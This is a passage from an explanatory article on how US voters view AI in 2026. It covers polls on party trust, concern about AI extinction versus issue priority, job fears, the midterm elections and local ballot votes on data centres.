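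Voters do not yet clearly trust either party more on AI. Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In the AP-NORC poll, people could answer "neither", and about four in ten did. Only about half of the people who identified with each party said their own party would do better. Voters in the Fox News poll, who had to choose, seem mostly to have named the party they usually support.

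### From concern to votes

The Argument's poll, which finished three months before Coxon resigned, asked voters whether AI was likely to cause extinction and which issues mattered most to them. While 27% thought extinction was likely, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

This leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two issues, or 7% of all those who thought extinction likely. Of the other 73% of voters, about 5% put AI in their top two. This difference could be due to rounding. Voters who believed AI would probably wipe out humanity were almost no more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue.

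Jain thinks that AI's dangers will stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares this with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections.

Opinions about jobs fit his explanation. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 62% of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of employed people were worried about their own job. In March 2026, 70% of Americans said AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). People can hold that opinion for years without voting on it if they think the jobs at risk are other people's.

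AI ranks high in at least one poll. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This is much higher than The Argument's 6%, but the Public First survey asked a different question and included other countries. People thinking five years ahead may give AI more weight than they would in deciding how to vote now, when rent and grocery prices are more pressing.

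Voters who care about AI also need some way to act on it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Witte's theory of fear appeals predicts that people who feel this way will try to avoid thinking about the danger. They may also be right that their choice between two candidates won't affect the danger, especially if they trust neither party on AI.

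The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first national elections after the warnings. Analysts at Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This suggests that concern about extinction had not become a reason to switch parties. It doesn't show that the warnings failed to worry people, since worried voters can't use AI to choose between candidates who agree about it.

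Voters did act when they had something specific to decide. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters opposed the data centres in nearly all of them. Opponents talked mainly about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some people who voted against the data centres may also have feared extinction, but they could have voted the same way without having heard of Coxon.
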